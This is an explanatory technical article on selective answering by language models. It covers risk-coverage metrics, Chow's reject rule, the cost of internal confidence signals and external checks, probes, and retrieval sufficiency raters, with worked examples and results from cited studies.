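# Checking a language model's answer with other models or retrieved evidence before giving it, and what the check costs

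## What selective answering is and how its errors and costs are measured

In selective answering, a question-answering system answers some questions and abstains on the rest, to make the answers it does give more reliable. This matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they write false answers as fluently as true ones, so readers often can't tell from the wording that an answer is false.

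Suppose a user asks what year the United States entered the Second World War, and the model answers 1942 instead of 1941. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses this example. The system built around the model can pass the answer on, abstain, or run a check before deciding. Abstaining may mean dropping the question or handing it to a person or a stronger model. A check could be a second model's opinion or a search of an encyclopedia, and it costs something every time it runs, even when the first answer was correct.

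Usually, the model writes an answer, a procedure scores it, and the system releases it if the score clears a threshold. Developers can instead train the model to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that such training fixes the rate at which the model answers, whereas an operator can move a threshold when an application needs more or less caution.

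### Coverage, risk and the two kinds of mistake

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. The system makes a false accept when it gives a wrong answer and a false reject when it withholds a right one.

Coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) need to be reported together. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most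 confident about. A fair comparison therefore measures both models at the same coverage.

The table lists ten hypothetical answers, sorted by score. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk of a system that releases that answer and every answer above it.

| Answer | Score | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.94 | right | 20% | 0% |
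| 3 | 0.91 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.86 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.82 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.72 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.61 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.55 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.40 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. With a threshold of 0.8, the system releases five answers, four of them right, so selective accuracy is 80% at 50% coverage. With a threshold of 0.5, it releases eight, six of them right, so selective accuracy is 75% at 80% coverage. With no threshold, it answers every question and is right 70% of the time.

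At 50% coverage there is one false accept (answer 3) and there are three false rejects (answers 6, 7 and 9). At 80% there are two false accepts and one false reject. The false-accept rate at 50% coverage is 33%, because one of the three wrong answers gets through. The selective risk is only 20%, because it divides the same error by the five answers given. Answering fewer questions does not always lower the selective risk. Cutting back from seven answers to three raises it from 14% to 33%, because answer 3 is wrong despite its high confidence.

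### Summarising the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret it as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random. For the ten answers, the AURC is the average of the last column, 0.19. Scores unrelated to correctness would give about 0.30 and a perfect ordering 0.06. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, uses a slightly different convention, joining the points with straight lines and starting the curve at zero coverage with a risk of 1. That would give 0.22 here instead of 0.19, but the difference shrinks as the number of questions grows.

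AURC depends on both how often the model is right and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Some researchers try to isolate the second by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering. According to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), the difference still depends on the model's overall accuracy, and selective risk is the wrong quantity to average over thresholds.

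AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, measures sorting more directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC does not take accuracy into account. A model that errs once in a hundred questions and has useless scores gets an AUROC of 0.5 and an AURC of about 0.01, though most people would be happy to use it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two systems of equal accuracy, one system's risk-coverage curve dominates the other's exactly when its ROC curve does. If the curves cross, the two areas can still rank the systems differently.

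It also helps to look at what the system withholds. At 50% coverage it withholds five answers, two of them wrong, so 40% of its rejections are correct. Zhang and colleagues connect this figure, G, to the selective risk r at coverage c and the risk r₀ without abstention:

r = r₀/c − G(1 − c)/c

With the toy numbers, 0.3/0.5 − 0.4 = 0.2, as in the table. The formula holds when the answers stay the same. A procedure that also rewrites answers gains or loses a further amount, equal to the errors it corrects minus the right answers it spoils, all divided by the number of answers given. Zhang and colleagues used this split to examine TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. About 84% of TruthRL's rejections were correct, compared with about 85% when they thresholded a good score on the model before TruthRL training, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. When an external check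 both filters and repairs answers, gains from repair can likewise be mistaken for gains from filtering.

### Chow's rule

These measures don't determine the threshold, which depends on the costs assigned to errors and abstentions. The standard treatment comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow looked for the recogniser with the lowest expected cost when noise or worn printing spoils the characters. Later writers usually credit the reject option to Chow's 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from that paper through El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), who framed it as a tradeoff between risk and coverage, to current language models.

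The rule is to answer only when the probability of being right, p, exceeds a threshold set by the cost of a wrong answer, W, and the cost of abstaining, A, assuming a right answer costs nothing.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, a wrong answer carries a penalty W, and abstaining carries a penalty A, then the expected penalty for answering is (1 − p)W. Answering has the lower expected penalty when (1 − p)W < A, which is the same as p > 1 − A/W.

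If an error is five times as bad as an abstention, the model should answer only when p, its probability of being correct, exceeds 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold to show that once p is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A check that refines the estimate of p without moving it across the threshold therefore doesn't change whether the model answers.

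Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a limit on how often the rule can withhold an answer when there are two possible answers. If the threshold is t, every rejected case has more than a 1 − t chance of being wrong, so the rejection rate cannot exceed the original error rate divided by 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.8, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time rejects at most a quarter of cases.

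People often cannot put W and A in the same units, for example when W is the harm from a wrong drug dose and A is minutes of a pharmacist's time. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives that avoid this problem. An operator can set the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and sometimes to choose at random when it equals the threshold. In the table, an operator who tolerates a risk of 15% can answer seven questions.

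Chow's rule requires scores that are true probabilities, whereas AURC and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table would leave both metrics unchanged but would move answers 4 and 5 below the 0.8 threshold. The original scores look reasonable as probabilities, since they add up to 7.08 and seven answers are right. If they are true probabilities, and an abstention costs 1 and an error 5, a batch like this one costs 7.5 on average under the rule, compared with 10 for abstaining on every question and 14.6 for answering every question. In the actual batch, answer 3 is wrong, so the cost under the rule is 10, the same as abstaining on every question. If a check had caught answer 3 and led to an abstention, the cost would have been 6 plus the cost of the check.

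Using a fixed penalty A for every abstention is a simplification. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that when an abstention sends the question to someone else, the output of the whole arrangement matters. A fixed penalty fits only if the next decision maker does equally well on every question passed along, but hard questions tend to be hard for the next decision maker too.

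### Internal signals and external checks

An internal confidence signal is a score that comes from the answering model alone. It can be the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer (the word fragments it reads and writes), the agreement among several samples from the model, called self-consistency, or the model's own judgment when prompted again to say whether the answer is correct. The second prompt adds a call but no new source of information, so the signal is still internal. An external check uses something beyond the answering model: another model, retrieved documents, or a tool such as a database or a proof checker.

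The argument for checking answers outside the model rests mainly on confident errors like answer 3. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten answers scored 0.9 is wrong, and it has the same score as the nine right ones. Gorbett and Jana make the same point about token probabilities, which show little uncertainty when a model is confident, whether or not it is right.

Drawing more samples from the same model may not help detect its errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples alongside each model's main answer and called an error self-consistent when all 16 had the same meaning. In larger Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors were as common or slightly more common, while other errors were much rarer. But self-consistent errors were often specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where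 Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that even among the 5% of answers that seemed safest by the model's own signal, other models disagreed markedly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

A second model can help even if it is no better than the first, as long as it makes different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana used one model to measure how improbable each token of another model's answer was. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this gave a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty, and the gap between the two models' accuracy made no clear difference. The models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the method failed badly in some cases. When Qwen-7B scored Mistral-7B's answers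 to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to gaps in knowledge that the two models share.

Larger commercial models share errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an exploratory comparison in which GPT models and the two smaller Claude models tested chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance. A retrieved document or a test run is further removed from the model's training than another model is, which is some reason to expect its errors to be more independent. However, a search can still return a page containing the same misconception the model learned.

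### Units of overhead

Overhead is the extra computation that a score or check adds to answering. Token probabilities add almost none, because the model computes them while it writes. Phalod therefore concludes that an extra pass is worthwhile only if it improves on token probabilities.

The simplest way to measure how much computation a check uses is to count model calls. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) count eight calls for self-consistency with eight samples and nine for a debate in which three models each make an opening statement and reply twice. A dialogue between a model and a verifier takes 2t calls if it ends on the verifier's t-th turn. Because one call may produce a single word and another several pages, many researchers count tokens instead. Counting floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that the hardware performs, also accounts for model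 size. A standard model needs roughly two of these operations per parameter for each token, so a model ten times as large needs about ten times as much computation for the same number of tokens.

A model takes longer to write text than to read the same amount. It can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel in a single pass, but when it writes, each new token depends on the one before, so 200 tokens take 200 passes, one after another. The arithmetic per token is similar, but writing uses the hardware much less efficiently because every pass has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again to produce one token. This is why Gorbett and Jana's method only has the second model read. They estimate that having it write its own answer would take between 1 and T times the resources of that reading pass, where T is the length of the answer in tokens. On grade-school mathematics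 problems, having the second model write its own answer also worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.62 for reading alone.

Calls can also run in parallel or one after another. Eight independent samples can run at once, taking about as long as the slowest one, but in a dialogue each turn has to wait for the previous one. The figures below are invented and assume a price of 1 unit per token read and 5 per token written; providers commonly charge more for writing.

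| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Longest run of writing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples, side by side | 8 | 800 | 1,600 | 200 | 8,800 |
| Four-call dialogue with a second model | 4 | 2,400 | 800 | 800 | 6,400 |
| One call that reads documents and gives a one-token verdict | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,005 |

Document reading takes the fewest calls and involves almost no waiting for generated text, but it uses the most tokens and costs the most. The samples use the fewest tokens. The dialogue costs the least and is probably the slowest. With models of equal size, floating-point operations follow the token totals, but document reading would need the least computation if a model a tenth as large did it. The table leaves out the time and any fee for the search.

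Published figures rarely cover every unit. Sedoc and colleagues report calls and dollars. They convert tokens to dollars at the providers' list prices on the day, so the dollar figures go out of date as prices change. They did not measure waiting time, because it depends on queues, server load, rate limits and how many calls run in parallel. The model's bill also leaves out the cost of handling questions after the model abstains. If a person has to take over each withheld question, the running cost depends largely on coverage, as *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* observes. A check that looks expensive per call may then save enough to cover its cost, by sending that person fewer questions the model had answered correctly.

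## How far a model's own confidence signals go, and what they cost

An external check is worth running only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than the answering model's own confidence scores do. Some of those scores are produced along with the answer and need no extra computation, while others take more computation than a small external checker. How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones varies so much with the task and the model that there is no single baseline for judging a check.

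### How the signals work

The confidence signals that take the least compute come from the token probabilities the model calculates while writing its answer, so they need no extra call. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. In practice developers add the logarithms, which ranks answers the same way. Long answers get low totals because they contain more tokens, so many developers divide the total by the number of tokens. Another signal is the entropy at each step, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

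A developer can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its full response, then gives a confidence from 0 to 100. This takes one extra call, or none if the model writes the number alongside its answer. The numbers tend to be too high. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) tested five models on questions about Wikipedia tables. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but it was right 76% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.52, so its confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.81 on the same benchmark.

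Self-judgement, often called P(True), takes one extra call. A developer gives the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "True", so the model generates at most one token. If the provider hides that probability, the developer can ask repeatedly, using one call each time, and count the "True" replies, a variant described in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026).

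Self-consistency draws several answers and uses the share that match the most common one as the confidence score. This works well for numbers and option letters, but free text can express the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy therefore groups the samples by meaning. A small second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the samples. If ten samples answer the question of when the United States entered the Second World War, and six give 1941 in various wordings, three give 1942 and one gives 1939, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Semantic entropy is still an internal signal, because the second model only compares the answers and adds no facts about the war. It typically takes 5 to 20 samples,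 according to *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. It needs training first, usually on answers labelled right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. These probes avoid the need to sample several answers to each new question. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports a five- to tenfold overhead for that sampling.

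| Signal | Extra calls | What the user needs access to |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 0 or 1 | Text only |
| Self-judgement | 1 | Probability of "True" |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 10, or 9 if the answer is one of them | Text only |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 10, plus the grouping model | Text only, if groups are counted |
| Probe | 0, or 1 if the model has to reread the answer | Activations |

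When a provider hides token probabilities, users can't use token-probability scores or the one-call form of self-judgement. Standard semantic entropy also needs these probabilities to weight each group of answers, but Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, note that counting the answers in each group works as a substitute. Users can use probes only if they run the model themselves or the provider shares the model's activations.

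### Does a second look beat the free scores?

Phalod's study tests whether one self-judging pass improves on two confidence scores computed from the same log-probabilities that choose the answer. It covers five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod computed the log-probability of each option, divided it by the option's length in tokens, and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer. Rescaling these averages to add up to 1 across the options gives one confidence score, and rescaling the undivided log-probabilities in the same way gives the other. The model then judged the chosen answer. The models wrote no text at either step.

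The table gives the AUROC of each score with the default judging prompt.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-judgement | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-judgement | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
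| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC, the extra pass did much better than the average for three models. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen-7B gained by more than statistical noise, and TinyLlama's self-judgement fell to 0.363, which is worse than guessing. One plausible reason for the contrast is that a model can detect an error in its reasoning but will repeat a misconception when it judges its own answer. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model also got only 28% of the ARC questions right, close to guessing among four options, so there was little knowledge for any score to detect.

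The wording of the judging prompt mattered for some models. When Phalod framed the task as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, while Qwen-7B's hardly changed.

The extra pass improves much less on the summed score than on the averaged one. Suppose one option has three tokens and a total log-probability of −6, and another has six tokens and a total of −12. Both average −2 per token, so the averaged score treats them as equally likely, while the summed score gives the shorter one 99.8% of the probability. Averaging can wipe out large differences between options, and on ARC it produced a score barely better than random. Much of Qwen-7B's improvement from 0.555 to 0.886 therefore reflects a weak baseline. The summed score, which also needs no extra pass, already reaches 0.753. On TruthfulQA, the summed score beat self-judgement for all five models.

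The AURC figures further weaken the case for self-judgement. On ARC, self-judgement lowered Qwen-7B's AURC only from 0.154 with the sum to 0.143, and for Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B the sum had the better (lower) AURC despite its worse AUROC. This reversal is probably due to better answers, since the sum sometimes picks a different option from the average and AURC also rewards accuracy.

For Qwen-7B on ARC, the benefit of the extra pass depends on how much error the operator accepts. At 20% error, the system can answer 67% of the questions with self-judgement and 68% with the sum. At 10% error, it can answer 46% with self-judgement and 33% with the sum, a difference that may well justify a call that writes one token. On TruthfulQA at 20% error, it can answer 35% with the sum and less than 1% with self-judgement.

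The scores that sorted answers better were not better probabilities. For Qwen-7B on ARC, the average gap between score and observed accuracy grew from 0.17 with the averaged score to 0.24 with self-judgement. An operator therefore can't use such a score directly in Chow's rule. Dong and Shinnou (2026) stress in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* that a threshold on such a score guarantees no particular error rate until someone calibrates it on labelled answers.

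Phalod tested small models on questions with fixed options. When a model writes freely, there are no options to compare, and a summed score mostly penalises longer answers. Model size also seems to matter. Going from Qwen-1.5B to Qwen-7B left the averaged score unchanged on ARC but raised self-judgement from 0.765 to 0.886.

### Accuracy beside cost

Seifi and colleagues measured many of these signals on twelve open models that read both images and text and have 2 to 72 billion parameters. They give each signal's cost as a multiple of the cost of producing the answer alone. The last column is the largest share of questions the system could answer with at most 20% of those answers wrong, averaged over all the benchmarks.

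| Signal | Cost | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, one sentence | AUROC, long answers | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Highest token entropy | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 22% |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 36% |
| Self-judgement | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 45% |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6× | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 37% |
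| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 41% |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 46% |

Kernel language entropy refines semantic entropy by using a graph of similarities instead of separate groups. It performed best overall, but its coverage was only one point higher than that of self-judgement, at more than five times the cost. The models were right 61% of the time on average, so a signal that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would let them answer roughly three quarters of the questions at the same risk, far more than any of the signals allowed.

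The table has two entropy rows because of temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The models answered at a temperature of 0.1, which puts almost all the probability on the top token and leaves little entropy to measure. Seifi and colleagues had the model write a second answer at temperature 1 just to compute the score. They list both this method and self-judgement at 2×, but a second long answer takes far longer to write than the one token self-judgement needs.

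Semantic entropy is less useful on multiple-choice questions, where the ten samples fell into only about two groups on average, so the score was often near zero whether or not the answer was right. A simple rule that used temperature-1 entropy for short answers and self-judgement for longer ones matched kernel language entropy's overall AUROC of 0.74 at 2× cost, with 48% coverage.

When the table was given as text instead of an image, Voss found nearly the reverse order. On TableBench, a harder set of questions about tables, self-judgement had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.77, depending on the model. Self-consistency and semantic entropy, with five calls each, scored between 0.81 and 0.86. Self-judgement scored lowest with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.42, although that model's stated confidence reached 0.76. Many of these questions need calculation, and calculation errors, unlike a fixed misconception,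 may vary from sample to sample. Voss also tried presenting the same table in four formats, such as HTML and CSV, and counting how often the answers agreed. That took four calls and scored between 0.78 and 0.85.

Other comparisons give mixed results. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, and two scores based on the similarity between sampled answers did best overall. Ding tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult questions from the science benchmark GPQA. Self-consistency correlated best with correctness, but stated confidence had the better AURC, 0.30 against 0.44. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance. All the signals were weak on competition mathematics in the same study.

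### Internal signals that cost more than an outside check

Almost all the time that semantic entropy adds is spent writing the samples. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives timings for a model with 4 billion parameters on part of one Nvidia H100 chip. For questions about long passages, the answer took 4.14 seconds, ten samples written as one batch took 4.41 seconds, and grouping them took 0.18 seconds. For shorter passages, the figures were 0.75, 1.28 and 0.13 seconds. Because the samples are written in parallel, the added wait is between one and two times the time taken by the original answer, even though the model writes about ten times as much text. Customers who pay by the token are still charged for all of that text.

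The grouping step also suggests roughly how much time and computation a small outside checker would need. A model of similar size that read the answer and a short document once would probably return a verdict in a fraction of a second. That is far less time than it takes to draw ten samples from the answering model, and the check would use less computation than even one sample.

Sampling extra answers does not always give a higher AUROC. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports AUROC alongside the number of tokens generated. On questions about news articles with Gemma4-4B, semantic entropy used 210 tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.61, while a score computed from the raw numbers behind the token probabilities reached 0.71 using only the answer's 21 tokens. Plain entropy over those 21 tokens reached only 0.46, so the choice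 among scores that need no extra tokens matters a lot. With Qwen3.5-4B on the same questions, semantic entropy did slightly better than the best such score the paper proposes, 0.76 against 0.75.

On programming tasks, checking answers by running the code can be faster than semantic entropy. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that semantic entropy with GPT-4o-mini took about 13 seconds per task, including 10 seconds of model calls after sampling. Running ten sampled programs on generated inputs and comparing their behavior took about 5.7 seconds, and a version with three programs and three inputs took about 2 seconds.

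### Whether models act on their confidence

In the methods described so far, a procedure outside the model applies the threshold. A simpler design lets the model decide whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence drives that decision. They asked 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability the model gave to its choice. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

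GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, and at a confidence of about 77% it was equally likely to answer or abstain. To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, while it read the questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed its activations toward low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed them toward high confidence. They chose the direction of the push by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where it barely did, so some of the effect on abstention may be built into the method. Still, together with the GPT-4o results, the experiment is good evidence that models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain.

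Models don't use their confidence signals very efficiently when choosing which questions to answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on the 43% it chose to answer. Its token-probability score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If that held for these questions, using a threshold on the score to select the same share of questions would have given at least 80% accuracy, however the scores were distributed.

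Explicit instructions didn't fix this. When the prompt told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but with a stated threshold of only 46%, it abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%, though the instruction called for an answer. Gemma hardly abstained under the same wording until the researchers found a paraphrase that worked. An operator who can read the token probabilities has more control by applying the threshold outside the model.

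Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes predicted both the stated confidence and the token-probability score, but they distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than that score did. Their AUROC was 0.59, against 0.62 for the score. There was no sign that the activations, at least at that point, held further information about correctness.

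### Probes in a retrieval system

A probe trained on answers that specialists had reviewed and judged did better at the bank Capital One. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps customer-support staff by retrieving passages from 8,500 internal documents and writing an answer from them. The probe takes as input the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for every token of the answer.

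It reached an AUROC of 0.772, against 0.663 for token probabilities. A small outside checker from the company Vectara, which compares the answer with the text the model was given, scored 0.590, and 0.634 after fine-tuning. Even with access to the source text, the checker sorted answers less well than token probabilities, which the model produces anyway as it generates the answer. The data are private, and this is one checker in one specialised setting, so the result is weak evidence about external checks in general.

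Without abstention, 90% of the answers were right. Withholding 30% of the answers raised this to 95% of those shown, but the system then showed only 73% of the right answers. This means about 24 of every 30 withheld answers were right. If staff have to look those up themselves, that could easily cost more than running the probe.

To run the probe, the system must pass the question, the documents and the answer through the model again. With seven documents, this took 206 milliseconds on average. Huang and colleagues cut that to 127 by stopping at the middle layer, which performed about as well. With a single document, the full pass took 88 milliseconds, but the system then withheld nearly half of its answers. The probe also relies on whatever documents the search retrieves. The search's recall within the first five results was 0.80, so some relevant material never reached the model.

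## Judging whether retrieved documents contain enough to answer

Systems like Capital One's use retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which a model answers from documents that a search has fetched. In such a system, a rater, usually another language model, can judge whether the documents contain enough to answer the question. The rater reads only the question and the documents, not the answer.

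*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave this check its usual definition. The retrieved text, or context, is sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. An answer is plausible if it is the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

Suppose the question is when the United States entered the Second World War, and the search returns a passage saying that Congress declared war in December 1941. A verifier needs a claim before it can check whether the passage supports it, and it would accept the answer 1941 and reject 1942. A sufficiency rater accepts the passage whichever year the model writes. It would also accept a passage that misprints the year as 1942, because that passage still yields a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, since a system in use has no answer key to compare the passage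 with.

Text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. The rater may combine facts from several passages but may not assume a link that none of them states.

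### How well a model can judge sufficiency

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. They made the set hard by including text that names the people or things in the question but lacks the answer. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall they published.

| Rater | Needs the correct answer | Accuracy | Insufficient contexts accepted, of 53 | Sufficient contexts rejected, of 62 |
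|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe, 24 billion parameters | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE-NLI, tests support for the correct answer | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Search for the correct answer's text | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

FLAMe, a smaller model built for rating, judged only six fewer cases correctly than the best version of Gemini, but all six were insufficient contexts that it accepted as sufficient. Those errors would allow a system that abstains on insufficient contexts to give unsupported answers.

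The similarity score that a search engine already computes is a poor substitute for a rater. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 135 questions about Mexican financial regulation for which a search had found at least one passage above its similarity threshold. For 35 of them, or 26%, the passages lacked some or all of the facts needed. In several cases the search had returned interest-rate notices for the wrong date. An earlier change to the same search system had raised the number of questions with a passage above the threshold from 25 to 44 out of 50, but the number whose passages contained the answer rose by one. AI agents did the labelling, and no expert in the field has checked it.

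### Why insufficient documents are a poor reason to abstain

The obvious rule is to abstain whenever the rater finds the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues tested leading 2024 models on three sets of questions. FreshQA covers facts that change over time, most HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and Musique questions require chaining two to four facts. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with sufficient and insufficient context.

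| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | Musique, sufficient | Musique, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89 | 41 | 83 | 50 | 68 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 44 | 83 | 61 | 72 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 33 | 74 | 40 | 67 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28 | 7 | 23 | 10 | 64 | 38 |

Joren and colleagues report that when the context was insufficient, the best models still answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time. Often the model had learned the answer in training. Sometimes the documents supplied one missing fact and the rest came from training. Models can also get yes-or-no questions right by luck, and the rater that judges whether the context is sufficient makes mistakes. On HotpotQA, 56% of the contexts were insufficient, so withholding every answer based on insufficient context would discard GPT-4o's right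 answers to about a third of all the questions.

How many right answers are lost by withholding answers when the context is insufficient depends on the questions. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, which Joren and colleagues chose so that the answers would depend on the context, the models were right only 8 to 23% of the time without sufficient context, so the rule would lose few right answers there.

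Current models can answer many questions correctly without relevant documents. Hu and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Qwen3.8 model, on questions about public regulations. On 98 questions whose passages held the whole answer, every model got at least 95 right. On 56 questions for which the search found nothing, accuracy ranged from 34% to 89%, probably because the models had seen the regulations in training. Accuracy without retrieved evidence would presumably be much lower for questions about a company's private documents.

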